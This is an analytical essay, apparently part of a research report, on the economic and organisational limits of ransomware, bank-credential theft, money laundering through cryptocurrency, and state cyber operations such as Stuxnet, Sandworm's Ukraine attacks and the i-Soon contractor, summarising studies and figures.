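Insurance can raise or lower the ransom a victim pays. A company that would lose $1 million by refusing to pay, but has only $200,000 in cash, can pay at most $200,000. A policy that covers ransoms up to $500,000 lets it pay up to $700,000, so the attackers have more to gain. If the policy instead covers $900,000 of the recovery costs, the company would lose only $100,000 by refusing, so it should not pay a ransom larger than that.

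Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, models ransom bargaining and finds that insurance lowers the ransoms attackers demand if they can see the insurance contract, because they know the company can afford to hold out. If they can't see it, this effect weakens, and insurance can raise payments and leave companies that are short of cash worse off. Capping the ransom a policy may cover can help.

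This seems to conflict with the Justice Department's account of Martino, in which knowledge of policy limits raised ransoms. The two may be compatible, since a company gains from showing its policy only if the policy makes refusal easier. A gang that steals a document saying the insurer will reimburse a $2 million ransom learns how much to demand. The Dutch finding that insured victims pay more, but not more often, fits policies that reimburse ransoms better than policies that make refusal easier.

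### What negotiators achieve

Negotiation itself may matter less than these circumstances. Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues (2025), in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox*, used the same 481 incidents along with 237 negotiation transcripts from 23 ransomware groups. They divide a negotiation into six stages:

1. The attackers decide whether to bargain or set a fixed price.
2. The victim decides whether to reply.
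3. The attackers decide whether to offer a discount.
4. They decide how large it should be.
5. The victim decides whether to pay.
6. The attackers decide whether to demand more afterwards.

Victims were more likely to pay after a high demand and a large discount than after a low fixed price. Meurs and colleagues attribute this to selection rather than to the bargaining tactic itself. Attackers demand more and leave room to bargain when the victim is rich or badly hurt, and only victims who are seriously considering payment negotiate long enough to get the discount. Once the analysis accounts for this interaction, the size of the discount no longer matters.

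The number of messages was the strongest predictor of a discount. Payment rates also rose with the number of messages, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Yet in the incident data, negotiations that took more days were less likely to end in payment. Both results can be true if victims who intend to pay write often and those who are stalling write rarely. Paying also takes messages, because the two sides have to test the decryption and arrange the transfer. So an AI chatbot that sent ten times as many messages would probably not increase payments in proportion.

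In 2025, somebody hacked the LockBit ransomware group and published the database behind its management panel, which covers a little over four months. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) identifies 208 negotiation chats in the database and analyses 51 of them. In many of the 208, the victim never wrote anything. The attackers followed a fairly stable script, including a standard message telling victims to be patient because replies could take several hours.

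The panel had 75 user accounts and 208 chats in that period, or fewer than two new chats a day, so LockBit was very unlikely to have been short of people to write the messages. Its difficulty was getting victims to answer. However, its brand was already weakened, and a more successful group might have had victims waiting for replies.

Still, bargaining with companies transformed ransomware. Meurs and colleagues cite Coveware's figures for the average ransom payment, which rose from $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to $1.13 million in the second quarter of 2025. They argue that payments rose because gangs learned to select victims and set prices, and that new kinds of attack can't explain the increase because most incidents still begin with stolen credentials. This is one of the strongest arguments that non-technical steps determine what ransomware earns, but it probably goes a little too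 far. Gangs can't demand a million dollars for one encrypted laptop, so they first had to get good at taking over whole company networks, which is technical work even when the tools are old.

### LockBit and the promise to delete

A victim who pays a ransom is relying on the attackers to keep a promise. When the attackers have encrypted files, the victim can check within hours whether the key works, and it usually does. In the Dutch data, which include about 120 paying victims, 2.5% (roughly three companies) never received a key, and another 6.7% received one that was late, incomplete or unusable at first. Meurs and colleagues also find that repeated extortion was rare.

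Victims can never check whether hackers have kept a promise to delete stolen data. For years, many advisers still told victims that LockBit would keep its promises. LockBit was the largest ransomware brand and risked losing future ransoms if it broke them, and data rarely appeared in public after a payment. In February 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency, the FBI and other police forces seized LockBit's infrastructure in Operation Cronos and found data on its servers that victims had paid to have deleted.

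The advisers were right that a gang has a reputation to protect, but wrong to expect that this would make it delete stolen data. Publishing data after a victim has paid hurts the gang's reputation because everyone can see it. Nobody outside the gang can see whether it has kept a copy, so LockBit had a good reason not to publish the data but almost no reason to delete it.

A rational victim should pay less if it doubts that the gang will delete the stolen data. If a company expects publication to cost it $1 million and believes that paying cuts the chance of publication from 80% to 20%, paying is worth up to $600,000. If it thinks the gang may keep a copy, sell it or lose it to other criminals, so that paying cuts the chance only to 50%, paying is worth up to $300,000.

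An extortionist with poor security can lose stolen data to other criminals, so paying him to delete it may not protect the victim even if he keeps his word. In June 2026 a new group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a company that provides market intelligence. Coveware says that somebody reportedly paid to have the data deleted, and that a second criminal group then turned out to have samples of it and the victims' names.

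The low payment rate for data theft alone fits this explanation, though companies may also have noticed that many published thefts did little lasting harm. The law firms that paid Silent Ransom show that victims with sufficiently sensitive files will still pay for a doubtful promise. Groups that only steal data lack credibility, and better hacking doesn't give them more. Coveware counts individuals and very small groups as "lone wolves", and their share of its cases rose from 13% to 17% in one quarter. Newcomers like these have even less credibility because they have no record that would help a negotiator predict whether they'll keep an agreement. If AI lets many more people carry out intrusions alone, their victims may well pay less often than those of established groups.

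Operation Cronos also cost LockBit most of its income. Payments to the group fell by about 79% in the second half of 2024, according to Chainalysis figures reported by CFO Dive. It is difficult to say how much of this fall came from victims' loss of trust, because police also seized accounts and decryption keys, governments imposed sanctions that made paying legally risky, and many affiliates left for a rival called RansomHub. LockBit was still recruiting newcomers to a cheap affiliate programme in early 2025, and its leaked panel labels 62 of the 75 accounts as "newbie". The group could replace its servers and staff within months, but it had much more trouble replacing experienced affiliates and regaining victims' trust.

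### Bans on payment

If ransomware is limited when victims refuse to pay, governments could try to ban payments by law. The United States did not adopt a ban in 2024, although record attacks in 2023 had revived the debate, TechTarget reports. The UK government has proposed forbidding operators of critical national infrastructure from paying. Meurs and colleagues discussed this plan in August 2025, when it was still only a proposal, so their data can't show the effect of such a ban.

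If a ban on ransom payments covered a fifth of victims, and these would otherwise have paid as much as the others, perfect compliance would cut gangs' ransom income by 20%. The gangs' response would depend on whether they can tell who is covered. They can easily recognise a power company or a hospital, and a gang that buys access from a broker can choose another listing. Covered organisations would then suffer fewer attacks and other companies would suffer more. A gang that identifies its victim only after breaking in may still encrypt everything, hoping the victim will pay secretly.

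A ban on ransom payments by local government would probably reduce the gangs' income more, per organisation covered, than a ban limited to utilities. In Sophos's survey, 72% of local and state governments whose data was encrypted paid the ransom, the highest rate of any sector, compared with 47% in energy and utilities and 45% in healthcare. The samples for individual sectors are small.

The Dutch results also suggest that a payment ban would mostly affect victims without recoverable backups, since those with them rarely pay anyway. For these victims, the decryption key may be the only quick way to restore a service. Supporters can answer that gangs would eventually stop attacking organisations that never pay, and that the prospect of a ban would push organisations with poor backups to fix them before it took effect. Both effects are plausible, but they take time, and a hospital attacked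 in the first month of a ban would not benefit from either.

Any future ban on ransom payments will be hard to evaluate because payments were already falling without one. Ransomware income fell by about 29% in 2024, according to Chainalysis's revised total. The United States adopted no ban that year, and police took down LockBit. A similar fall after a ban would be weak evidence that the ban worked, unless payments fell much faster among the organisations it covered than among others.

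## Laundering and cash-out

After a victim pays, the attackers still have to turn the payment into money they can spend without leading the police to them. Fifteen years ago this was probably the hardest part of stealing from bank accounts, and thieves had far more stolen passwords than they could use. Ransomware gangs collect cryptocurrency, which removes bank thieves' main difficulty but leaves others.

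### Why stolen bank passwords were cheap

In the 2000s, criminals offered passwords to online bank accounts for at most about 5% of the money in the accounts. It seems odd to sell access to $5,000 for $250 if you could take the $5,000 yourself. Florêncio and Herley, in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010), explain the low price by a shortage of money mules. Their argument starts from American consumer law:

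1. A bank must refund a consumer if a thief transfers money out of her account online. Under Regulation E, a Federal Reserve rule, she loses at most $50 if she reports the theft within two days.
2. If a password were enough to send money beyond trace and recall, a dishonest customer could send her savings to a secret account of her own, claim fraud and collect a refund. Banks promise refunds and stay in business, so such transfers must be hard to make.
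3. A thief who has only a password can therefore make only transfers that the bank can reverse. Irreversible ones, such as sending cash through Western Union, normally require somebody to appear in person, show identification and sign.
4. A mule solves this problem. She receives the reversible transfer in her own account and sends an irreversible one to the thief.
5. Mules are much scarcer than passwords, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can steal.

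The table follows a stolen $9,000 through a mule who keeps a 10% commission.

| | Before the victim notices | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief's gain equals the mule's loss. Many mules thought they had found a real job working from home. Few had much money, so banks often had to absorb debts that the mules could not repay.

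The first four steps explain why thieves need mules, but only the fifth makes mules the bottleneck. *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2012), by the same two researchers, collects figures for this fifth step. One network of infected computers, Torpig, gathered 8,310 bank passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Brian Krebs, who says he interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to a gang. Using all of Torpig's passwords would therefore have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The network company Cisco claimed that stolen passwords might outnumber available mules by as much as 10,000 to one.

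The low price of passwords is weaker evidence. Florêncio and Herley had argued earlier that cheating on criminal markets depresses all prices on them, and they note that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. They name banks' fraud detection as another possible bottleneck. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the mule supply, because a bank that freezes suspicious accounts sooner uses up mules faster. If a mule's account survives for five transfers instead of one, the thief needs only a fifth as many mules.

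The thieves' choice of targets also suggests that getting money out mattered more than getting into accounts. In 2007 the four largest American investment firms managed about $4.75 trillion but attracted less than 1% of phishing attacks. PayPal handled $12 billion of payments and attracted 40% of phishing sites. Fidelity, one of the four firms, protected accounts with only a username and password, while PayPal offered customers a second check. PayPal's name was probably more familiar to people who received random phishing emails, which could explain part of the difference. But PayPal also existed to let strangers pay each other, whereas Fidelity's customers mostly left their savings in place.

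If the argument is right, halving the number of stolen passwords would hardly have reduced theft, because thieves would still have had many more passwords than money mules to empty the accounts.

### Businesses that had no guarantee

Regulation E does not protect business accounts. Krebs objected that small and medium-sized businesses were the main victims of stolen banking passwords and bore the losses themselves. The security blogger jabenninghoff largely agrees in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. He adds that Florêncio and Herley support their case with business thefts that banks reversed, and neglect those that banks could not reverse.

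In their five examples, thieves took about $5.0 million from four companies and a charity, and the banks blocked or recovered about $4.0 million of it, leaving an average loss of roughly $206,000. Florêncio and Herley assume only $10,000 per victim when they estimate how much thieves could take from small businesses. If 1% of 1.25 million American businesses lose that much each year, the total is $125 million. At $206,000 each, it would be $2.6 billion. Cases that make the news are probably much larger than typical ones, so the true total may be well below $2.6 billion, but $125 million could easily be too low.

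The objection also weakens the second step of the argument, because a bank that does not have to refund a business has less reason to make irreversible transfers difficult. However, the lack of a refund affects who loses the money more than it affects what the thieves need to move it. The thieves took an average of about $1 million from each of the five victims. At just under $10,000 per mule, moving that much would take around 100 mules.

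### Three banks behind most spam

Sellers who advertised fake watches, pills and pirated software through spam had willing customers, but those customers paid by credit card, so each seller needed a bank that would accept card payments on its behalf. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues ordered goods from the advertised websites and used the card records to identify these banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

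Sellers could replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but a new bank took days or weeks. That delay is better evidence that banks were scarce than the heavy use of three banks, since sellers might all have chosen the cheapest. Banks also commonly held back 10% of such a seller's revenue for up to six months, in case customers demanded refunds. A seller with $20 million in yearly sales could therefore lose about $1 million of withheld revenue when a bank dropped it.

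One bank acted soon after the study appeared. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that the Norwegian parent of a Latvian bank confirmed it had stopped working with the customer concerned. The article also notes that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

Complaints to Visa and Mastercard then provided a much larger test. Brand owners bought counterfeit goods from the websites, traced the sellers' bank accounts and complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 sales organisations over two years. Nearly all the accounts named in complaints disappeared within 30 days. The table shows what happened to a seller after one of its accounts stopped being used, with or without a complaint.

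| Outcome of the next purchases | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No successful payment | 18% | 21% |

The complaints drove sellers away from their banks, but most sellers found another bank. The complaints hardly changed the share of cases in which payments stopped altogether. For pharmacies, that share was even slightly lower after complaints (13%) than without them (18%).

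Pirated software was the exception. Payments stopped for 6 of the 16 accounts with complaints, compared with 8 of the 44 without. These numbers are small, but the sellers' messages support the finding. One organisation told its partners that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a forum member wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" ("OEM" was the trade's name for pirated software). McCoy and colleagues think the campaign worked because it covered all the software sellers and pursued every new account they opened, so even banks used to risky customers had no reason to accept them.

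The pharmacies survived, but selling became harder. Some began asking new customers for photo identification to keep out investigators, and others disguised pharmacy sales as cosmetics or groceries. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Two software sellers kept their banks simply by removing the products of the company that had complained.

Payment processing for counterfeiters later adapted to the pressure. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a talk at the security association USENIX, describes intermediaries that specialise in taking card payments for counterfeiters despite complaints. In other kinds of fraud, card networks have rarely cut off the banks that handle the payments, according to BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte*. A Visa executive testified that locking out individual crooks was not worthwhile because they could get around it. Restricting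 access to banks therefore limited counterfeit sales only where somebody kept closing the replacement payment channels.

### What cryptocurrency changed

Thieves who steal from bank accounts need money mules to turn payments that a bank can reverse into ones it cannot. Ransomware gangs do not need mules to collect a ransom, because the victim buys bitcoin and sends it to them, and no bank can reverse that payment.

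A ransomware gang also has more time to launder its money than a bank thief does. It can keep a ransom in its own wallet for months, whereas stolen money in a mule's account loses its value as soon as the victim complains. A temporary shortage of mules could therefore wipe out a bank thief's income, but a shortage of launderers only delays the gang's, unless the police find the wallet's keys in the meantime.

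*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026), by two researchers at the ride-hailing company Grab, argues that fraudsters cannot simultaneously operate on a large scale, keep costs low and spread their proceeds across many accounts. Scripts can create fake customers cheaply, but every account that receives money needs a person who can pass an identity check, and the cost per person does not fall as more are recruited.

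In one case of promotional fraud on a platform, only 16% of the users flagged by a crude warning sign were fraudsters. He and Loh could identify fraudsters with over 91% precision by looking for places where flagged users' payments converged. The fraudsters had evidently reused a small number of recipients. This is one case on a platform that checks identities, and He and Loh expect this constraint to weaken where criminals can exchange cryptocurrency with few checks.

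Ransomware gangs are often paid in bitcoin, so they have to hide the trail on its public ledger and find somebody who will exchange the coins for ordinary money. Some launderers do this through mules, renting bank and exchange accounts from people willing to take the legal risk. A gang can also sell its coins at a discount to a dealer, who then has to deal with the banks.

### A small part of a large market

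Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered more than $82 billion through cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020. It attributes $16.1 billion of the 2025 total to Chinese-language networks, which advertise mainly on Telegram. Ransomware groups received $820 million that year, equal to about 1% of the total, or 5% of what the Chinese-language networks handled.

Ransomware accounts for so little of the money laundered that a shortage of overall laundering capacity is unlikely to limit it. If AI-assisted attacks raised ransom income tenfold, launderers would have to handle another $7.4 billion, or 9% more than in 2025. The amount they handle has been growing by around 50% a year, so an increase of that size would normally take two or three months. Ransom income also fell between 2023 and 2025 while laundering kept growing, which is hard to explain if laundering capacity was limiting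 ransom income.

Still, the $82 billion measures only what launderers handled, not how much more they could have taken. It may also count some money more than once, because one service often passes funds to another. If every dollar passed through five services and Chainalysis counted it each time, the distinct money would total only $16.4 billion, and ransoms could be 5% of it.

Estimates of this market also vary. Chainalysis calls its figure a lower bound. A Senate Banking Committee document cites a rival firm, TRM Labs, which says that Chinese networks processed over $100 billion, more than six times Chainalysis's figure. A larger market would make ransomware's share even smaller. The two firms probably define the networks differently, because they nearly agree on all illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025, which TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) puts at $158 billion and Chainalysis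 at $154 billion. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) also raised the estimate of illicit flows in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion, largely after identifying more organisations that serve criminals, such as vendors on the Cambodian marketplace Huione.

A more serious problem is that gangs may not have access to the whole market. Mule operators in the Chinese-language networks post almost exclusively in Mandarin, seemingly for Chinese-speaking customers. A Russian-speaking gang might rely on a few launderers it knows, and losing them could hurt it even if other launderers have plenty of capacity. In December 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency disrupted a Russian-language network that had laundered billions for cybercriminals, drug gangs and wealthy Russians. Ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims the following year, so losing that network does not seem to have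 made attackers cut back, though many other things also changed.

The Chinese-language networks grew so quickly mainly because people want to move money out of China, and hacking had little to do with it. Tom Keatinge of RUSI, a British defence and security institute, told Chainalysis that wealthy people in China want to move money abroad despite government limits. The networks can exchange that money for criminals' coins. The supply of launderers therefore depends partly on Chinese capital controls, and more ransomware would not necessarily exhaust it.

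### Fees and waiting times

If launderers were scarce, gangs would have to give them a large share of each ransom. Services that deal in "Black U", the networks' term for cryptocurrency from crimes, sometimes sell it at 10% to 20% below the normal rate. A criminal who accepts that discount keeps 80% to 90% of the money, so free laundering would raise his income by 11% to 25%. Getting twice as many victims to pay would double it.

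By contrast, stolen passwords sold for 5% of an account's balance, which left almost all the value to whoever could empty the account. But password buyers also had to allow for the many passwords that would yield nothing, while a ransomware gang already has its money when it looks for a launderer. Comparing the two percentages therefore exaggerates how much easier cash-out has become. The 10% to 20% figure for laundering also comes from advertised discounts, and a gang that uses several services may pay more than one fee.

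In the last quarter of 2025, Black U services cleared transfers of more than $10,000 in 1.6 minutes on average, which does not suggest a queue. That time covers a single exchange, and a launderer may need many before the money is safe to spend. Services that depend on people were less consistent. One operator warned that it could meet same-day requests only if mules were available, and it charged about $4,220 extra for long-distance trips.

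Chainalysis also measured how long each type of service took to handle its first $1 billion. Black U services took 236 days, and mule networks took 1,277. Some of the difference may be because the services started at different times, since a service that opens in a larger market should grow faster. But the difference also fits He and Loh's claim that cash-out grows slowly when each additional account needs another person, and that cryptocurrency can relax this limit. Mules may well remain scarce for crimes that still end in a bank account.

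Freezes are the main danger to criminals' money while it is being moved. Chainalysis suggests that criminals have moved away from large exchanges partly because exchanges can freeze funds. Yet The Defiant's *Crypto Crime Hits Record $154 Billion as Sanctioned States Turn to Blockchain* reports that stablecoins, tokens that follow the price of a currency such as the dollar, make up 84% of illicit crypto volume. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can also freeze them. If freezes cost criminals much of their income, they would presumably avoid these tokens. But much of this volume comes from governments evading sanctions, and ransomware gangs may be more careful.

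Successful laundering does not end the danger either, since investigators can seize a criminal's assets later, as they did with the negotiator Angelo Martino.

### North Korea's $2 billion

North Korean hackers are a much harder test of laundering than any ransomware gang. They stole at least $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 51% more than the year before, bringing their estimated total to $6.75 billion, according to Payment Expert's *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025* (2025). Garcia's *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (2025) puts their share of all cryptocurrency stolen that year at about 59%.

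Most of the money came from one theft. In February 2025 the hackers took about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, after compromising a developer's laptop at another company whose platform Bybit used (Fortune, 2026). That is nearly 1.8 times what all ransomware groups received that year. The FBI quickly blamed North Korea, and exchanges and tracing companies around the world could follow the coins on public ledgers. If large sums were impossible to launder, the hackers should have failed to launder this one.

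The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* says that the hackers converted 86.29% of the stolen ether, the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network, into bitcoin within a month. At the value on the day of the theft, that is about $1.26 billion, or $42 million a day. Chainalysis's figure for all Chinese-language laundering networks is almost the same, at $44 million a day.

By then, at most 13.71% of the ether, worth around $200 million, had been frozen or left unconverted. Exchanges and police therefore stopped no more than that before the conversion, though they could have frozen some of the bitcoin later.

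Converting ether into bitcoin is also only part of the work, because the North Korean government cannot pay most suppliers in stolen bitcoin. *How North Korea Pulled Off $2 Billion in Crypto Theft in 2025* (Bashir, 2025) cites Chainalysis's finding that North Korean laundering typically takes 45 days. CrowdStrike, a security company, judges that the stolen billions were "almost certainly laundered". Neither finding shows how much North Korea could spend, and it may have had to sell such notorious coins at a large discount. Even at a 20% discount, it would have kept about $1.6 billion of the year's thefts.

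There is some evidence that laundering slowed the hackers down. ThaiCERT's *North Korea Amasses Over $2 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2025), which summarises Chainalysis, reports that they attacked less often in 2025 and spent more time laundering. They may have held back because they already had too much to launder. They may equally have preferred a few very large targets, whose proceeds took longer to launder. At the rate they converted funds in the first month after the Bybit theft, they could have converted everything they stole in 2025 in about 48 days. Conversion therefore did not limit them for most of the year, though the final exchange into ordinary money might have.

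An ordinary gang cannot copy all of this, because North Korea's hackers do not fear arrest at home and their government can accept heavy losses when converting the stolen funds. But a gang with a $500,000 ransom has less than a two-thousandth as much to hide as the Bybit thieves, and far fewer people are looking for it.

### What happened after Huione lost its channels

Huione ran a "guarantee" marketplace on Telegram, where launderers advertised and customers could leave money in escrow until the job was done. Like the middlemen on criminal forums, it helped people who had no reason to trust each other do business. Launderers were also reviewed, so even a new gang without personal contacts could find someone to launder its money. Coinspeaker's *Chainalysis: Crypto Money Laundering Surged to $82 Billion in 2025* (2026) puts the cryptocurrency transactions linked to Huione at more than $49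 billion.

Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit declared the Huione Group a "primary money laundering concern", a label it uses to cut foreign firms off from American banks. According to Chainalysis, the launderers carried on without interruption because most of them already advertised on several platforms. Huione had given them a place to meet, but they kept their own coins, accounts and customers.

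Chainalysis does not give the launderers' volumes before and after these actions. Despite the phrase "without interruption", there may have been a temporary fall like the one after the 2018 booter takedown, which would hardly show in a yearly total. Launderers' discounts would be a more sensitive measure. If they had widened from 15% to 30% after Telegram's removals, criminals would have lost a further 15% of their proceeds even at the same volume. Chainalysis reports only one range of discounts and does not compare them over time.

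Arresting launderers does more than shutting down a place where they meet, but enforcement is still small compared with the market. Chinese authorities prosecuted 3,032 people in 2024 in cases that involved laundering through cryptocurrency. In January 2026 South Korean customs officers broke up a ring that had moved $102 million, which is less than three days' volume for the Chinese-language networks at their 2025 rate of $44 million a day.

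## What limits state operations

State budgets pay government hackers' salaries, so they don't have to make a profit or launder money. They can spend a year inside one ministry without stealing anything they could sell. North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency to raise money, is the main exception. Government hackers also have little reason to fear the police at home. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight employees of the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, according to Insurance Journal's *US Indicts Slew of Alleged Chinese Hackers, Sanctions Company Over Spy Campaign* (2025). That ministry runs the Chinese police, so the accused were fairly safe from arrest while they stayed in China.

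States face different limits from criminals. A spy service that wants a particular minister's emails can't switch to an easier target, as a gang can when one company proves too difficult. Its hackers also need the support of a large organisation and often permission to act, and what they steal has no value until somebody uses it.

### Why few cyber commands do much

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. The political scientist Max Smeets thinks only a few of them actively carry out operations, such as the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, according to *No shortcuts* (Nakayama, 2023), a review of his book. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) summarises the book's explanation, which is that a command needs people, exploits (ways of taking advantage of software flaws), other tools, infrastructure and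 an organisational structure. Smeets thinks people matter most.

Many of these people never write an exploit. Support staff register accounts and buy tools, and "targeteers" propose targets and estimate collateral damage. Lawyers review the plans. Linguists and analysts predict how people in the target network will react, and strategists work out what an attack is supposed to achieve. Smeets gives the example of American hackers who wipe an Iranian oil company's server perfectly but don't change Iran's foreign policy.

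Smeets thinks outsiders pay too much attention to zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. One study he cites estimated that the US government kept dozens of them a year, rather than hundreds or thousands. Rob Joyce, then head of the National Security Agency's hacking unit, said that persistence and focus would get an attacker into any large network without zero-days. Joyce had some reason to play down his agency's secret exploits, but known flaws stay useful for a long time. According to Smeets, makers of industrial control software take an average of 150 days to fix a flaw.

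Servers for a single operation can be cheap. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent a little over $95,000 on infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election. A command spends more beforehand, when it maps foreign networks, builds databases of possible targets and sets up realistic copies of systems to test its tools on.

The small number of active states fits Smeets's argument, but it would also fit a shortage of skilled hackers, or governments that set up a command for prestige and never wanted to attack anyone. Iran and North Korea are on the list and many richer countries are not, so willingness probably matters a lot. His "people" also include bug hunters, developers and operators, so the claim that people matter more than exploits doesn't mean that non-technical work matters more than technical work. An AI system that did the bug hunters' job well would ease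 part of the limit he describes, although the command would still need its lawyers and linguists.

### What Stuxnet's makers had to know

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-studied attack on industrial machinery. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, argues that intelligence was its main expense. The attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure in their centrifuges. Engineers often pass on such details in person and leave no document for hackers to copy, so somebody had to spy on the plant from inside.

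In *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), Slayton estimates that the Stuxnet attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran only tens of millions on defence. She calls these order-of-magnitude figures, and other estimates differ widely. Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024) reports that the Dutch newspaper Volkskrant put the development cost at $1 billion. A comment beneath Cluley's post *Stuxnet* quotes an estimate of $20 million by Costin Raiu, a former head of research at the security company Kaspersky.

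The estimates may cover different things. If the malware cost $20 million and the whole operation, including the spies, cost $300 million, free malware would have saved the attackers only about 7%. The estimates come from different people, so this shows only how small the technical share could be.

Ralph Langner, an industrial security expert, disagrees that such attacks need a state's resources, and argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that others could copy the method for less. Schneier (2013), in *More on Stuxnet*, quotes a passage, apparently by Langner, estimating that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could skip that work, but would still need to learn how the plant works and would probably get only one attempt before its engineers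 disconnected the machines.

Slayton estimates that Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months. She also thinks that both sides valued the programme at around $10 billion a year. At that rate the delay was worth up to $2.5 billion, so the attack could have been worth several hundred million dollars to the attackers, even though Iran could defend itself for much less.

Stuxnet alone can't support a general rule about costs. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, calls it a likely outlier and suggests estimating the chance of success from war games and cyber ranges. Slayton had already asked an organiser of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a break-in takes. The organiser said the exercise didn't record attempts, because that would have distracted the participants, and was too artificial to be a good source of data anyway. Software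 can now log every attempt by an AI agent without distracting anyone. The artificiality is harder to fix, since a simulated plant has no engineers with unwritten knowledge.

In his 2013 study of Stuxnet, Jon Lindsay also describes the complexity of such attacks as an obstacle. He concludes that cyber capabilities slightly increase the power of strong states over weak ones. That is plausible if the main difficulty is learning about the target, because strong states already have spies who can do this.

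### Speed, intensity and control in Ukraine

Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) offers a more general explanation of why such operations disappoint. He looks at operations meant to manipulate, disrupt or damage something, all of which depend on secretly exploiting a system that somebody else designed. He leaves out operations that only collect information. Hackers want speed, severe or widespread effects, and control over both the system and the effects, but Maschmeyer argues that improving any one of these tends to worsen the other two. Hurried hackers make mistakes because they know the system less well. Wider access gives more people a chance to notice the hackers. Careful control takes time and usually means affecting fewer machines.

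He tests this on five operations in Ukraine that he attributes to Russian-sponsored hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Immediate effect | Strategic value to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Computers down for up to 20 hours, but working again before the vote | Negligible |
| Power companies, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours | Negligible |
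| Kyiv substation, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes around midnight | Negligible |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, and victims in 65 countries | Measurable |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets | Negligible |

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies began in May 2014, when a group known as Sandworm sent phishing emails to their employees. The group needed another five months to reach the control systems and 14 more to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015 the hackers disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' phone lines with calls and later wiped computers to delay repairs. Employees switched the old equipment to manual control and restored power within six hours. The outage amounted to about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily electricity use. The hackers needed luck to achieve even this, because all the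 affected companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it.

For the attack on Kyiv a year later, Sandworm built malware that could have permanently damaged the equipment. It failed because the hackers overlooked that the control system reversed network addresses, so their commands went to the wrong addresses.

NotPetya was quicker to prepare and did far more damage. Sandworm hid data-destroying malware in an update for a popular Ukrainian accounting program, and the malware spread by itself, even to the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer estimates that it cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its 2017 economic output. The United States responded with sanctions and charges against six Russian military intelligence officers. Ukraine continued to move closer to the European Union.

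These cases support the trilemma only moderately well. There are five, all attributed to hackers working for one country, and almost any failure can count as a loss of control in hindsight. The Kyiv attack took longest but caused the shorter of the two blackouts, so it fits the theory only because Maschmeyer rates it by the damage it could have done.

Healey objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* (2022) that Maschmeyer's theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer maintains in his reply, *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022), that operations become less effective as the goal becomes more urgent and important, because they always rely on secrecy.

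This trade-off holds only if everything else stays the same, and AI could loosen it. An AI system that read the manuals and tested the malware might have caught the reversed addresses and saved months of study, giving Sandworm both more speed and more control. AI would help less with the risk of discovery, which also depends on how closely defenders are watching.

NotPetya also shows that an attack can do a lot of harm and have little strategic value. It did little for Russia's aim of keeping Ukraine out of Europe, but its victims still lost their data. A government that doesn't mind such results can do a lot of damage without solving the trilemma.

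### i-Soon's prices and unwanted data

In February 2024 somebody published internal files from i-Soon, a hacking contractor that worked for China's police, its Ministry of State Security and its army. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* calls the leak an unprecedented look inside such a contractor. The files showed government agencies deciding what they wanted and contractors competing to supply it. SentinelOne had not yet confirmed that the files were authentic, but American charges a year later described much the same business.

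According to the Justice Department, i-Soon charged the two ministries roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Darkweb IQ puts the average price of criminal access in early 2026 at $439, so i-Soon's prices were about 23 to 171 times higher. The comparison is imperfect because an inbox may contain the intelligence itself, while a criminal login only provides a way in. But the gap fits the idea that access to a chosen target costs far more than access to any vulnerable target.

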